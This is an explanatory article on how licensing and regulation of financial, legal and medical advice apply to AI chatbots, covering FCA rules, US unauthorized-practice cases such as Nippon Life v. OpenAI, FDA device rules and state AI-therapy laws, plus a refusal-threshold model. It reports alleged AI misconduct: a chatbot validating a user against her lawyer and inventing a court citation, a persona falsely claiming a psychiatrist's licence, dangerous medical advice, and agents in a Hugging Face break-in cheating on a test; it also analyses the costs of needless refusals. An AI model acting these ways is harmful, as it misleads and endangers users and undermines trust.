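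The FCA's guidance makes an exception where users must control the settings and inputs so closely that they, rather than the software, generate the signal. Someone who gives a chatbot a list of funds, a formula and instructions to rank them might fit this exception, but a user who only asks "should I buy this?" would not.

The impartial observer also has to consider the context, including the companies' terms, which tell users not to rely on the answers as professional advice. These terms may not help the companies much, because advice is still advice when the recipient is free to ignore it. The observer would ask how a customer could reasonably have understood the particular reply, which may be confident and specific and carry no warning.

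A stronger argument concerns location. Under British law, some advice from an overseas company is excluded from regulation if the company has no permanent place of business in the country for such activities and the customer made the first approach. An American company whose users come to it unprompted might rely on this exclusion, depending on how it has organized and marketed its British business. The exclusion does not depend on whether the assistant is general-purpose.

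British law also offers a precedent for considering a service's main purpose. It has a separate exclusion for newspapers and some information services if their principal purpose is neither to give investment advice nor to lead people to buy investments. The FCA's remark about what the tools are set up to do resembles this reasoning, though a private, tailored reply is not much like a newspaper column.

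The FCA's statement seems too broad. Most replies about money are probably unregulated because they are factual or name no particular investment. OpenAI's approved reply to the stock question, which declines direct advice and mentions index funds in general, may well be unregulated for this reason. But a clear recommendation to buy a named fund is hard to distinguish from the software signals that the FCA already treats as advice. A user who had lost money could ask a court to reject the FCA's view, and the court could do so. Until then, the FCA's view matters most in practice, because the FCA decides whether to take action.

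A bank gains little from the FCA's position. The perimeter report contrasts general-purpose models with models "deployed specifically to provide financial advice", and a bank's help bot fits neither category. The bank set it up to answer questions about accounts and products, but it may give advice by accident. Article 53 does not exempt accidental advice, and the bank remains responsible even if it rents the model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

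### The FCA's response to the Mills Review

The FCA's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*, led by FCA executive director Sheldon Mills and known as the Mills Review, reported on July 6, 2026. It recommended that the FCA consider within three to six months, so by early January 2027, whether to expand the perimeter to cover general-purpose models (Scottish Financial News, *FCA weighs AI regulation as review warns of risks to financial consumers*). The recommendation assumed that these models are currently outside the perimeter. If Fatchett is right, some of what the models do is already inside it, and the FCA could act without new legislation.

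Research for the review found that more than a quarter of UK consumers trusted assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for financial guidance. Later figures suggest that many users misunderstand their position. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) describes two surveys:

- In April 2026, an FCA-commissioned survey presented 5,026 consumers of financial services with a scenario in which a general-purpose AI tool gave advice about investment options. Only 40% correctly identified that there was no formal route to compensation or redress.
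- In July, the FCA surveyed 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. About 80% of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing, and 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that financial information generated by AI was regulated.

The July survey covered only people interested in investing, so the 80% does not describe young adults in general.

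The FCA responded by asking for clearer warnings. In a speech on October 19, Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, asked providers of general-purpose tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" when the tools generate financial information or advice, but she set no deadline. The FCA was taking up six of the review's seven recommendations in its existing work, but according to Professional Adviser's report of the speech, its answer was "not simply to expand our remit, but to make the existing boundary clear". Three days later, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, confirmed in an interview for Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) that the regulator would not push for new legislation on AI. Parliament and the government set the perimeter, so they could still change it without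 a request from the FCA.

Disclaimers could correct some of the misunderstanding that the surveys found, if people read them, but they do much less to settle whether an answer legally counts as advice. A warning may help to show that a factual answer was only information. Under the FCA's guidance, though, adding a warning to "this fund is a very good buy" does not make it factual information.

### Assistants that act for the customer

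Some assistants can now carry out tasks as well as answer questions. In the April survey, 20% of consumers said they would probably or definitely use one that acted on its own within limits they had set. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a web page dated November 24, sets out what the regulator expects of firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to develop and deploy such products in financial services. Regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported. The FCA has promised to work with the industry and AI companies on a framework for agents' identity, the authority customers delegate to them, and accountability for what they do.

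A firm that deploys an agent to move pensions may need permission even if the agent never recommends anything in words. In the 2025 reply to the AI company, the DRCF paper pointed to a separate regulated activity, arranging deals in investments, which covers arrangements that bring about a transaction. A firm can do this without dealing directly with the consumer. Telling an assistant to avoid "investment advice" therefore doesn't address this risk, and a bank also needs to restrict the transactions the assistant can carry out.

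## What the law counts as practicing law or medicine

Financial regulation depends on what a reply recommends, while American rules on law and medicine depend more on who is doing the work. With some exceptions, every state allows only licensed people to practice law or medicine, and an unlicensed person can break the rule even by giving correct advice. Some of these rules are more than a century old, and courts now have to decide whether a tenant who asks ChatGPT how to fight an eviction has received legal services and, if so, from whom.

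### Why American definitions of legal practice differ

Lawyers call the offence unauthorized practice of law. The ban exists to keep unqualified advisers from harming the people they advise and from undermining the legal system, as Pierga (2026), in *GPT, Esquire*, explains. No single national definition exists, and the states have settled on quite different ones:

- **Texas** includes "the giving of advice or the rendering of any service" that requires legal skill or knowledge, such as preparing a will.
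- **Illinois** courts have used a definition from 1933 that extends to "all advice to clients" in matters connected with the law, and all action taken for them.
- **Missouri** bans unlicensed "law business", which includes advising someone on the law, or helping to draw up a legal document, "for a valuable consideration", meaning payment or something else of value.
- **Michigan** has a narrower test. In *Paul Dressel v Ameribank* (2003), the state's Supreme Court worked out a definition from the purposes of the statutes. It held that practicing law means helping someone in matters that need legal discretion and profound legal knowledge. A bank that charged customers for filling in standard mortgage documents had not done so.

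Some state courts claim the final say on what counts as practicing law, so reading the statute is not always enough. Missouri's Supreme Court has held that an exhaustive definition is impossible, that the final definition belongs to the court, and that the legislature may only assist by providing penalties. Professional bodies also issue opinions, some of them surprising. According to an article by Spahn in the *Richmond Journal of Law and Technology*, the Virginia Bar decided in 1994 that a non-lawyer could give a company legal advice and even call herself its "general counsel".

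These differences matter to a bank whose assistant helps customers with a power-of-attorney form. The assistant could probably tell customers in any state which box takes the date, but telling them which powers to grant a relative is advice under the Texas and Illinois definitions. In Missouri the bank could argue that it charges nothing for the help, though a court might treat the customer's other fees as payment. A bank that serves the whole country will probably find it easier to write one rule that satisfies the strictest states than to have the assistant work out where each customer lives.

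### Books, kits and form-filling software

Courts had to separate legal information from legal advice long before chatbots. In the 1960s, lawyers' organizations tried to suppress Norman Dacey's *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book that helped readers plan their estates without a lawyer. Markovich (2026) recounts in *When technology & regulation clash* that courts eventually decided general legal information is not individual advice, even in a practical format. Markovich heads a trade association for legal technology companies and argues for looser rules, but the court decisions on printed materials broadly support this account.

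Missouri's Supreme Court applied the same idea in 1978 to a do-it-yourself divorce kit, which contained blank forms and instructions on how to fill them in and where to file them. The court let the sellers keep selling it as long as they gave no "personal advice as to legal remedies" or their consequences. It relied on a case in which Florida's Supreme Court allowed Marilyn Brumbaugh to sell legal forms and type what customers had written, but not to correct their errors and omissions or advise them on which remedies they had.

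Software made that line harder to apply, because a program can choose the words that a customer of Brumbaugh's would have had to supply. The fullest account of how a court dealt with this is in the US District Court for the Western District of Missouri's *Janson et al v. LegalZoom.com, Inc*, a class action against a company that sold legal documents online. A LegalZoom customer who wanted a will went through these steps:

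1. The customer answered an online questionnaire, which skipped questions that earlier answers had made irrelevant.
2. An employee checked the answers for spelling, completeness and consistency.
3. The software put the answers into a template written by lawyers and removed the sections that did not apply.
4. An employee checked the formatting, then printed the document and posted it to the customer, who had not seen it before.

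LegalZoom compared its website to the divorce kit, while the customers compared it to a real estate broker in an older Missouri case who had interviewed clients and then prepared their deeds. The customers wanted their money back because nobody at LegalZoom was licensed to prepare the documents in Missouri. They did not allege that the documents contained mistakes, and the named customers had never believed they were getting legal advice.

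The court refused to throw out most of the case against LegalZoom. It saw "little or no difference" between the company's website and a lawyer who asks a client questions and then writes a document from the answers, according to *Missouri Federal Court Says LegalZoom Could be Engaged in the Unauthorized Practice* (2011). In the court's view, using a computer instead of pen and paper did not change the essence of the transaction. The court did not settle whether LegalZoom had broken the law, because it left open a factual question about the company's role.

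LegalZoom had in effect placed a topic restriction on its staff. It trained them not to recommend forms or give legal advice, and told them they could be fired for even coming close. The restriction did not end the case, because the customers were complaining about what the software did. A deployer could make the same mistake by telling an assistant not to "give legal advice" while letting it draft a tenant's appeal.

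A vendor's advertising can count against it. In a case about software that prepared bankruptcy forms, the federal appeals court for the western states found that the vendor had practiced law in California. According to FindLaw's *Software Provider Liable for Unauthorized Practice of Law in Ninth Circuit*, the vendor's website offered advice on loopholes, called the program an "expert system" and compared its service to that of a "top-notch bankruptcy lawyer". The software also went well beyond clerical help, for instance by deciding where in the forms to put the customer's information.

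A chatbot built on a large language model resembles the divorce kit less than any of these programs do. Missouri customers who gave LegalZoom the same answers received identical documents, made from text that lawyers had written in advance. ChatGPT can write a new argument for each user and defend it when the user objects. But users of a general-purpose assistant direct the work far more than LegalZoom's customers did, so the AI company can argue that the user is the author.

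### The exemptions in Texas and North Carolina

Texas resolved its dispute over legal software by changing its definition of practicing law. In January 1999, a federal judge held that *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program for preparing legal documents, was practicing law under the existing definition, and later banned its sale in the state. While the publisher was appealing, the legislature exempted computer software and similar products that "clearly and conspicuously state" that they are no substitute for a lawyer's advice. The Fifth Circuit then cancelled the ban in *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology Inc* (1999).

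The disclaimer has a much greater effect in Texas than in British financial regulation, because it helps take the product outside the definition of practicing law. The FCA can still treat "this fund is a very good buy" as advice when a warning follows it. TexasLawHelp's *Limits on Non-Lawyer Help in Court Cases* says the Texas exemption also covers products offered through a website.

It is less certain that the exemption covers a chatbot, but the legislative history favours it. *Exemptions for legal self-help materials from law practice definition* (1999), an analysis the House Research Organization wrote for Texas legislators, reports that opponents warned of "cyber lawyers", interactive videos that could question users and give opinions on their particular problems. Opponents wanted such programs to meet the same licensing requirements as human lawyers. Supporters answered that self-help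 materials were cheap, that no consumer complaints about them had been documented, and that people could understand a warning. The legislature passed the exemption after hearing this objection, so a court would have some reason to apply it to a chatbot that gives personal legal opinions. But the warning must be clear and conspicuous on the product, and a sentence deep in a company's terms of use might not qualify.

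North Carolina's exemption is more demanding. The state bar and LegalZoom settled a long dispute in 2015 and agreed to support new legislation (Rogers, 2016, *N.C. Law Regulates LegalZoom, Other Legal Doc Providers*). The resulting statute, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Exemption and additional requirements for website providers* (2016), exempts websites whose software generates a legal document from a consumer's answers. The provider must meet seven conditions and register each year with the state bar, which may not refuse the registration.

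A language model would struggle to meet several of these conditions. A lawyer licensed in the state must have reviewed every template, including "each and every potential part thereof" that could appear in the finished document. No lawyer can review in advance text that a model writes anew each time. The provider also may not disclaim liability or limit the damages a consumer can recover, and AI companies' general terms commonly do both. A deployer could still use the exemption if the model only asked questions in plain language and passed the answers to a conventional program that fills in approved templates.

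### England and Wales

In England and Wales, by contrast, anyone may give legal advice unless a specific rule forbids it. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six activities for authorized people: appearing for someone in court, conducting litigation, preparing certain documents such as transfers of land, some probate work, notarial work and administering oaths. The list does not include general legal advice or writing wills.

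A chatbot is therefore allowed to tell an English tenant to appeal against an eviction order and explain which arguments to use. In Illinois, the same reply would fall under "all advice to clients" if the user counts as a client. If the English chatbot also started court proceedings on the tenant's behalf, it might be conducting litigation, which is a reserved activity.

Separate laws require authorization for some advice, notably immigration advice given in the course of a business. Pretending to be a solicitor or barrister is an offence. A company that gives careless advice may have to compensate the person who relied on it, whether or not the work was reserved.

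The difference also affects what a deployer's contract allows. OpenAI's usage policy restricts tailored advice only where giving it requires a licence, so that clause would not normally stop an English housing charity from offering a legal advice chatbot. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review advice on someone's legal rights, wherever the charity is.

### The facts alleged in Nippon Life v. OpenAI

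The most important American test so far is a lawsuit that Nippon Life (2026), the American arm of a Japanese insurer, filed against OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on March 4. It is among the first to accuse an AI company of practicing law through a chatbot. The details below about the user's conversations are Nippon's allegations, which no court has tested.

Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance from Nippon through her employer, Nippon Express USA, a separate company. Nippon paid her benefits from 2019, when she reported problems with her hands and elbows, and stopped in November 2021 after deciding she was no longer disabled. She sued, and the two sides settled in January 2024. Dela Torre gave up all claims connected with the policy, and the court dismissed the case permanently.

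A year later Dela Torre told her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement. The lawyer replied that she had signed a release and the case could not be reopened. She uploaded the reply to ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer was gaslighting her. ChatGPT answered that he was. She fired her lawyers, told ChatGPT about the settlement and asked how to undo it. ChatGPT produced legal arguments for reopening the case and drafted a motion, which she filed herself.

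The court denied the motion in February 2025, finding that Dela Torre had simply had "second thoughts". By then she had also filed, by Nippon's count, 21 motions, eight notices and statements, and a subpoena in the closed case. She had started a second lawsuit against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to it. Nippon counts 44 more motions, demands and similar filings in that case. One filing cited a court decision that does not exist. When Nippon's lawyers asked ChatGPT about the decision, it gave them the same false citation and a summary.

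Nippon's claim that ChatGPT wrote all the filings rests partly on their style, including small icons that also appear in ChatGPT's answers. The ChatGPT conversations themselves would be stronger evidence. But in court papers Dela Torre has described ChatGPT as a tool designed for people in her position, and OpenAI's defence does not depend on denying that she used it.

### The legal arguments in the case

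Nippon claims that OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break the settlement, aided her misuse of the courts, and practiced law without a licence. It wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order that OpenAI stop practicing law in Illinois. Such an order could in effect require a topic restriction for the whole state.

Nippon relied on the Illinois Attorney Act, which provides that "no person" may practice as an attorney without a licence. A second Illinois statute, the Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act of 1917, forbids companies to provide legal services. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, calls the 1917 act the obvious fit for a company accused of giving advice through a chatbot, but Nippon did not plead it. A ruling that the Attorney Act does not apply would therefore leave open whether the 1917 act does.

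OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case on May 15, 2026. It argued that ChatGPT is not a person and "neither has nor uses any degree of legal ...", as RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reported. OpenAI called the product a research aid that improves access to the courts. It said Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use a tool to do so, and that the judge in her case could deal with any bad arguments. OpenAI also argued that a system that predicts words cannot have the knowledge and intent that Nippon's other claims require.

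Nippon replied that it had sued OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a manufacturer is responsible for its tool. It argued that the way OpenAI trained the model showed the necessary intent, and alleged that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations. Nippon later pointed the court to OpenAI's report on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had described the AI agents responsible as "hyperfocused" on a goal and as taking action to cheat on a test. Nippon argued that this description contradicts the idea of a program that only predicts the next word.

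The argument that ChatGPT is not a person does little to help OpenAI against the licensing claim. Companies routinely act through machines, and the Missouri court saw no essential difference between a lawyer's questions and LegalZoom's. OpenAI's point about self-representation is stronger, because if Dela Torre was the one practicing law, on her own behalf, then OpenAI was not. People who represent themselves may use law books and forms, and LegalZoom, unlike OpenAI, was selling finished documents made from its own templates.

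Kalish and Pierga both think a human in ChatGPT's place would clearly have broken the law. Kalish compares the chatbot to an unlicensed friend who gave the same advice. Pierga argues from a Minnesota decision in which becoming a lawyer's client depends on whether a reasonable person would rely on the advice. But that decision concerned advice from an attorney, so it does not directly define unauthorized practice. Kalish's comparison is more persuasive, because ChatGPT's reply dealt with one person's dispute and led to documents written for that dispute.

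OpenAI's usage policy had restricted tailored legal advice since at least February 2023, which casts doubt on the allegation in Nippon's complaint that the terms did not prohibit using ChatGPT for legal advice until October 29, 2025. The complaint treats that delay as a sign of complicity. The earlier date does not help OpenAI much, because it suggests that the company recognized the risk years before Dela Torre's first question, while ChatGPT kept answering legal questions.

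Eran Kahana, a lawyer who writes on AI, argues in Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* that the case belongs under product liability, the law on defective products. The court would then ask whether OpenAI could reasonably have designed ChatGPT to prevent a foreseeable harm. Kahana proposes a topic restriction that would make ChatGPT refuse to give "tailored legal conclusions", with no way for the user or the conversation to override the refusal. A warning in the terms would not be enough. Kahana acknowledges that no court had yet applied product liability to generative AI in this way. Such a strict design would also deny help to many people who cannot afford a lawyer.

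The case was still pending on October 9, 2026. The ban on unauthorized practice exists mainly to protect clients, and Nippon was never ChatGPT's client. If the court dismisses the licensing claim but keeps one of the others, companies could face liability for harm a chatbot's legal help causes the user's opponent, without the court deciding whether the chatbot practiced law.

### DoNotPay and the New York bill

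Regulators can also act against a company for what it claims about a legal chatbot. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a service it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, alleged in September 2024 that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to settle, and the FTC finalized its order in February 2025. The company had to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It may no longer advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

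The order does not forbid DoNotPay from helping people with legal problems. The FTC had to decide only whether the advertising misled customers, not whether the service practiced law. Claims of deceptive advertising are the easiest for a deployer to avoid, because it controls its own marketing. But it also has to check the assistant's replies, which can exaggerate what the service does.

New York legislators have considered going further. When Nippon sued in March 2026, they were advancing a bill to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and to let affected users sue, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. As introduced, Senate Bill S7263 would also make a chatbot's owner liable for a substantive reply that would amount to unlicensed practice if a human gave it, in law, medicine and a number of other professions. Telling users that they were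 talking to a machine would not be enough to avoid liability, so a Texas-style warning would be of little use in New York if the bill became law in that form.

### Practicing medicine without a licence

American states also ban the unlicensed practice of medicine, and their definitions usually centre on diagnosis and treatment. California's statute applies to anyone who "diagnoses, treats, operates for, or prescribes for" an illness or injury without a licence. A leaflet on the side effects of a blood-pressure drug does none of these things, but an assistant that tells a patient to double the dose comes much closer, because it recommends treatment for a particular person.

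A California lawsuit now tests how far this reasoning goes. The parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death in October 2026, as Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reported. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive, and that it was effectively practicing medicine without a licence. Choosing doses for a patient is ordinary medical work, so the alleged conduct fits the definition well. OpenAI could still argue, as it did in Chicago, that ChatGPT is a tool and not a person practicing a profession.

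Patients can also sue without relying on licensing law, so someone harmed by bad advice may have a claim even if a court decides that nobody practiced medicine. In a case described in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that dangerous and inaccurate advice from ChatGPT led to a delay in seeking care that ended in a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs.

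Britain again relies less on a general ban. The Medical Act 1983 makes it an offence to pretend to be a registered doctor but does not forbid others from discussing diagnosis or treatment. Other laws restrict particular acts, such as prescribing certain medicines. A British health chatbot is therefore more likely to be restricted by medical device rules than by a ban on unlicensed medical advice.

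### Claiming to be a doctor

A false claim to hold a licence is easier to prove than unlicensed practice, because nobody has to decide where information ends and treatment begins. Pennsylvania alleged a false claim of this kind in 2026 when it sued Character.AI, whose users create and talk to chatbots with invented personalities. The state objected to a character that presented itself as a psychiatrist and claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence.

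Character.AI tells users that its characters are not real people and that they should treat what the characters say as fiction. That may be a good answer for plainly fictional characters, but it is less convincing when a user describes symptoms of depression and the character replies that it is licensed to assess them. The reply contradicts the notice when the user has a reason to believe the character.

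California's AB 489, in force since January 1, 2026, extends the state's existing bans on false medical titles to companies that develop or deploy AI systems. An AI system or its advertising may not use terms, letters or phrases that falsely imply a health care licence, or imply that a licensed human is providing the care or advice when none is. Each prohibited use counts as a separate violation, and the boards that license health professionals can enforce the law.

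An assistant can still discuss health under AB 489. Saying "Common causes of dizziness include dehydration" doesn't imply that the assistant has a licence, but naming it "Dr. Anna" could break the law before it answers any questions. A deployer needs a separate rule against implying a licence, because a filter that looks for medical advice may let through a reply such as "Yes, I'm a registered nurse." The risk is greatest when users can ask the assistant to play a role.

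### When software counts as a medical device

An assistant that never claims a licence may still need approval as a medical device. Federal law defines a device partly by its purpose, so software can qualify if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such devices. In January 2026 it revised its guidance on clinical decision support, meaning software that helps with decisions about patients' care.

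Congress has excluded some of this software from the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices or laboratory tests.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the professional need not rely primarily on the software.

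Software for patients fails the third condition, even if it meets the others. Suppose a hospital offers two versions of an assistant that suggests a new dose of a blood-pressure drug. The version for doctors might be exempt if it shows the guideline and the patient data behind each suggestion. The version for patients would not be exempt, even if it displayed identical text. Patients often have no choice but to trust a suggestion, because they lack a doctor's training to notice when it is wrong.

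The 2026 guidance relaxed the FDA's position on software for professionals, a change that does not apply to assistants for patients. The agency had previously expected exempt software to offer a list of options. It now does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

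Even when its users are doctors, a language model may not meet the fourth condition. It can give a plausible explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer, or cite a study that does not support that answer. Quoting the relevant part of a guideline, with a link, would let the doctor check the answer against the source.

Software that doesn't qualify for the exemption isn't necessarily a device. An assistant that books appointments or explains in general terms what a drug does may not have a medical purpose in the legal sense. The FDA also leaves unregulated many low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle, such as software that suggests more exercise. The harder cases are assistants that suggest a diagnosis from a patient's symptoms or a dose from test results.

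Whether a general-purpose assistant is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it for. The FDA can infer this from advertising, other statements and the circumstances in which the product is sold. A company that markets a chatbot for writing and research can say that diagnosis is just one of the ways people happen to use it, but a clinic that offers the same model through a button labelled "Check my symptoms" has given it a medical purpose. The clinic's contract with the AI company will not change that, so the clinic should determine whether its product is a device before it writes the restriction.

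### State laws on AI therapy

Several states have passed laws specifically about chatbots and mental health. Published counts put the number at six or seven, but the laws have less in common than a count implies. Three passed in 2025 show the range:

| State | Who must comply | What the law forbids or requires | Maximum penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Anyone offering therapy to the public, and licensed therapists | No therapy by AI; therapists may use AI only for support tasks | $10,000 |
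| Nevada | AI providers, therapists and schools | No claims that AI can provide mental health care; no systems specifically programmed to provide it | $15,000 |
| Utah | Suppliers of mental health chatbots | Chatbots allowed, with duties on disclosure, privacy and advertising | $2,500 |

The Illinois law, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, comes closest to banning the activity itself. A company may not provide or advertise therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for administration and some other support, such as preparing notes, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make therapeutic decisions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy.

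An Illinois deployer still has to decide what counts as therapy. A general explanation of breathing exercises looks like self-help material. A chatbot that asks about someone's panic attacks every evening, remembers the answers and adjusts its suggestions looks much more like treatment, even if its maker calls it a wellness coach. A general-purpose assistant can move from general explanation to something like treatment during one long conversation.

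The restrictions in Nevada's AB 406 depend more on how a company presents and builds its product. An AI provider may not state or imply that its system can provide professional mental health care, or that a chatbot is a therapist. It also may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to do work that would require a licence if a human did it. The word "specifically" probably protects a general-purpose assistant that answers an occasional question about anxiety, but it would not protect a therapy app built on the same model. Therapists may use AI for administrative work but not to treat patients directly, and public schools may not use it to replace counsellors in mental health work.

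Utah's HB 452 allows mental health chatbots of the kind Illinois forbids, but regulates them. The chatbot must make clear that it is an AI before the user starts, again after a week without use, and whenever the user asks. The supplier may not sell users' identifiable health information, and the law limits advertising inside the conversation. A supplier has a defence against some claims if it keeps and follows a detailed written safety policy, files it with the state and meets other conditions.

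The same chatbot could therefore be unlawful in Illinois and lawful in Utah. A deployer that operates in both states has to either run two versions or follow the Illinois rules in both. A single version is simpler to run, but it denies Utah users a service their legislature decided to permit. None of the three laws requires an assistant to refuse every question about mental health, and giving a crisis line's number to someone in distress would not break any of them.

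## Deciding how strict the restriction should be

The law and the AI company's terms rule out some answers but usually leave many others up to the deployer. An English housing charity may lawfully advise a tenant to appeal against an eviction, and a clinic's assistant may explain in general terms what a drug does, but either organization could still tell its assistant to decline. The deployer has to weigh the harm of refusing before it writes its rules, because error rates measured against those rules will not show that the rules are too strict. For example, if the charity forbids its assistant to answer any question about eviction, a test against that rule will count turning a tenant away as a correct refusal.

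### A threshold for refusing

Suppose an answer to a certain kind of question harms the user with probability p and otherwise helps. Let H be the cost of the harm, and R the cost of refusing someone whom the answer would have helped. On average, answering costs pH. Refusing costs (1 − p)R, because only the people whom the answer would have helped lose anything. The deployer should refuse when

pH > (1 − p)R, which is the same as p > R/(R + H).

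If a harmful answer is 20 times as bad as a needless refusal, then R = 1, H = 20 and the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. With p at 3%, answering 1,000 questions produces a loss of 30 × 20 = 600 and refusing them produces a loss of 970, so the assistant should answer. With p at 6%, the losses are 1,200 for answering and 940 for refusing, so it should refuse.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of H to R, and the ratio of 20 is an example. If the harm is 100 times as bad as a needless refusal, as it might be for questions about chest pain, the threshold falls to about 1%. If it is five times as bad, perhaps for questions about a parking fine, the threshold is about 17%.

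In the formula, p is the probability of harm, which is usually lower than the probability of an error. If a chatbot misidentifies a rash that clears up by itself, for example, the error does no harm. Most published studies measure errors or a reviewer's opinion of the risk, so any estimate of p involves some guesswork.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes a refused user comes to no harm, but they may follow a worse source, such as a forum post, or ignore the problem. If q is the probability that a refused user suffers the same harm anyway, the expected loss from refusing is qH + (1 − p)R, and the threshold rises to (R + qH)/(R + H). With R = 1, H = 20 and q = 5%, the deployer should refuse only when p exceeds about 9.5%, twice the original threshold.

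*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured the risk of inaction in cases where doctors had asked specialists for advice. Panels of physicians rated the possible actions in each case. Advice from individual models had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were failures to recommend something the patient needed, and a bare refusal recommends nothing. But doctors had already found these cases difficult, and a patient whom a chatbot turns away can still see a doctor, so 37% is far too high a value of q for everyday questions.

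The formula also doesn't account for who bears each loss. A harmful answer can bring the deployer a lawsuit or a fine, while a refusal mostly hurts the user, and the deployer may never hear about it. A bank that counts only its own losses might set R at 0.1 instead of 1, which lowers the threshold from 4.8% to about 0.5%. It would then refuse questions it should answer for its customers' sake. By contrast, an AI company that gains from frequent use and caps its liability, as Google does, bears little of H and has less reason to refuse.

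Finally, a deployer can choose something between refusing and answering in full. For example, an assistant can help with a personal medical problem by preparing the user for a doctor's appointment, while leaving the advice to the doctor. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared two versions of such an assistant with a plain chatbot. The study was offered to 5,960 American adults. Clinicians rated all three as similarly safe but found the preparation assistants more comprehensive, and people who used these assistants were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. The study surveyed people right after the conversation, so it could not show whether their appointments went better.

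### The case for a wide restriction

People ask for advice about things they do not know, so they often cannot tell when the answer is wrong. Unlike a licensed adviser's clients, people who rely on a general-purpose assistant may also have nobody to complain to and no right to compensation. The FCA's response to the Mills Review does not close that gap in Britain.

Users' trust makes errors more dangerous. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. About 48% of the 63 had followed the advice, and only 19% had checked it against another source. Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media, though 63 people are too few for precise comparisons.

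A wide restriction could prevent the kind of harm alleged in a lawsuit against OpenAI. Scott Winters, a former Florida pastor, sued in San Francisco in July 2026, and no court has yet tested his allegations. According to Quartz (2026), Winters consulted ChatGPT for months about dizziness and unstable blood pressure. It allegedly told him to rest in a recliner and said he would need to see a professional only if he had eight to ten more episodes. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* reported his claim that the chatbot drew on his faith to talk him out of going to hospital, weeks before a nearly fatal embolism. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" (MDLinx, *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him*, 2026).

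If Winters's account is accurate, a refusal would probably have served him better, because he might have gone to a doctor instead. In terms of the formula, q was low and H was very high. According to Pain News Network's *Lawsuit Claims ChatGPT's 'Unlicensed Practice of Medicine' Led to Teen's Death*, the parents of Sam Nelson allege in another lawsuit that ChatGPT advised him to take Xanax for nausea from a high dose of kratom, a herbal drug. He died in 2025 from combining the two with alcohol. Lawsuits like these cannot be used to estimate p, because they leave out the people the same chatbot helped or did not affect.

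### The case for a narrow restriction

Refusing protects people only if they have somewhere better to go. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer and gets no help from an assistant may go to the hearing unprepared. If that makes a needless refusal five times as bad, so that R is 5 and H is still 20, the threshold rises from 4.8% to 20%. An assistant that is too permissive for people with a lawyer could therefore still be too strict for people without one.

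Similarly, many British savers who would benefit from financial advice do not get it, a problem known as the advice gap. Targeted support should eventually help some of them, but few firms can offer it yet. A customer whose bank refuses to discuss pensions may leave the money where it is for years, which is sometimes a bad financial decision.

Many people already use chatbots to decide whether they need to see a medical professional, and they still have to make that decision if the assistant refuses to help. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice to patients, cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

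People often misjudge what medical care they need when they decide by themselves. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of how well people and programs judge what care a set of symptoms needs. Lay people were right in 47.3% to 62.4% of cases and language models in 57.8% to 76.0%, so a model that is wrong a quarter of the time could still be an improvement on people's own judgment.

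A narrow restriction can also harm people who never used the assistant, as Nippon Life alleges in its lawsuit. A deployer that offers legal help should include this harm in H.

### What models know and what users get from them

A model that does well on written cases may still be of little help to its users. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, cite an experiment in which models were about 95% accurate when they read medical cases directly but only 34.5% accurate when lay people had to convey the details. They attribute most of the drop to information that people left out or described wrongly.

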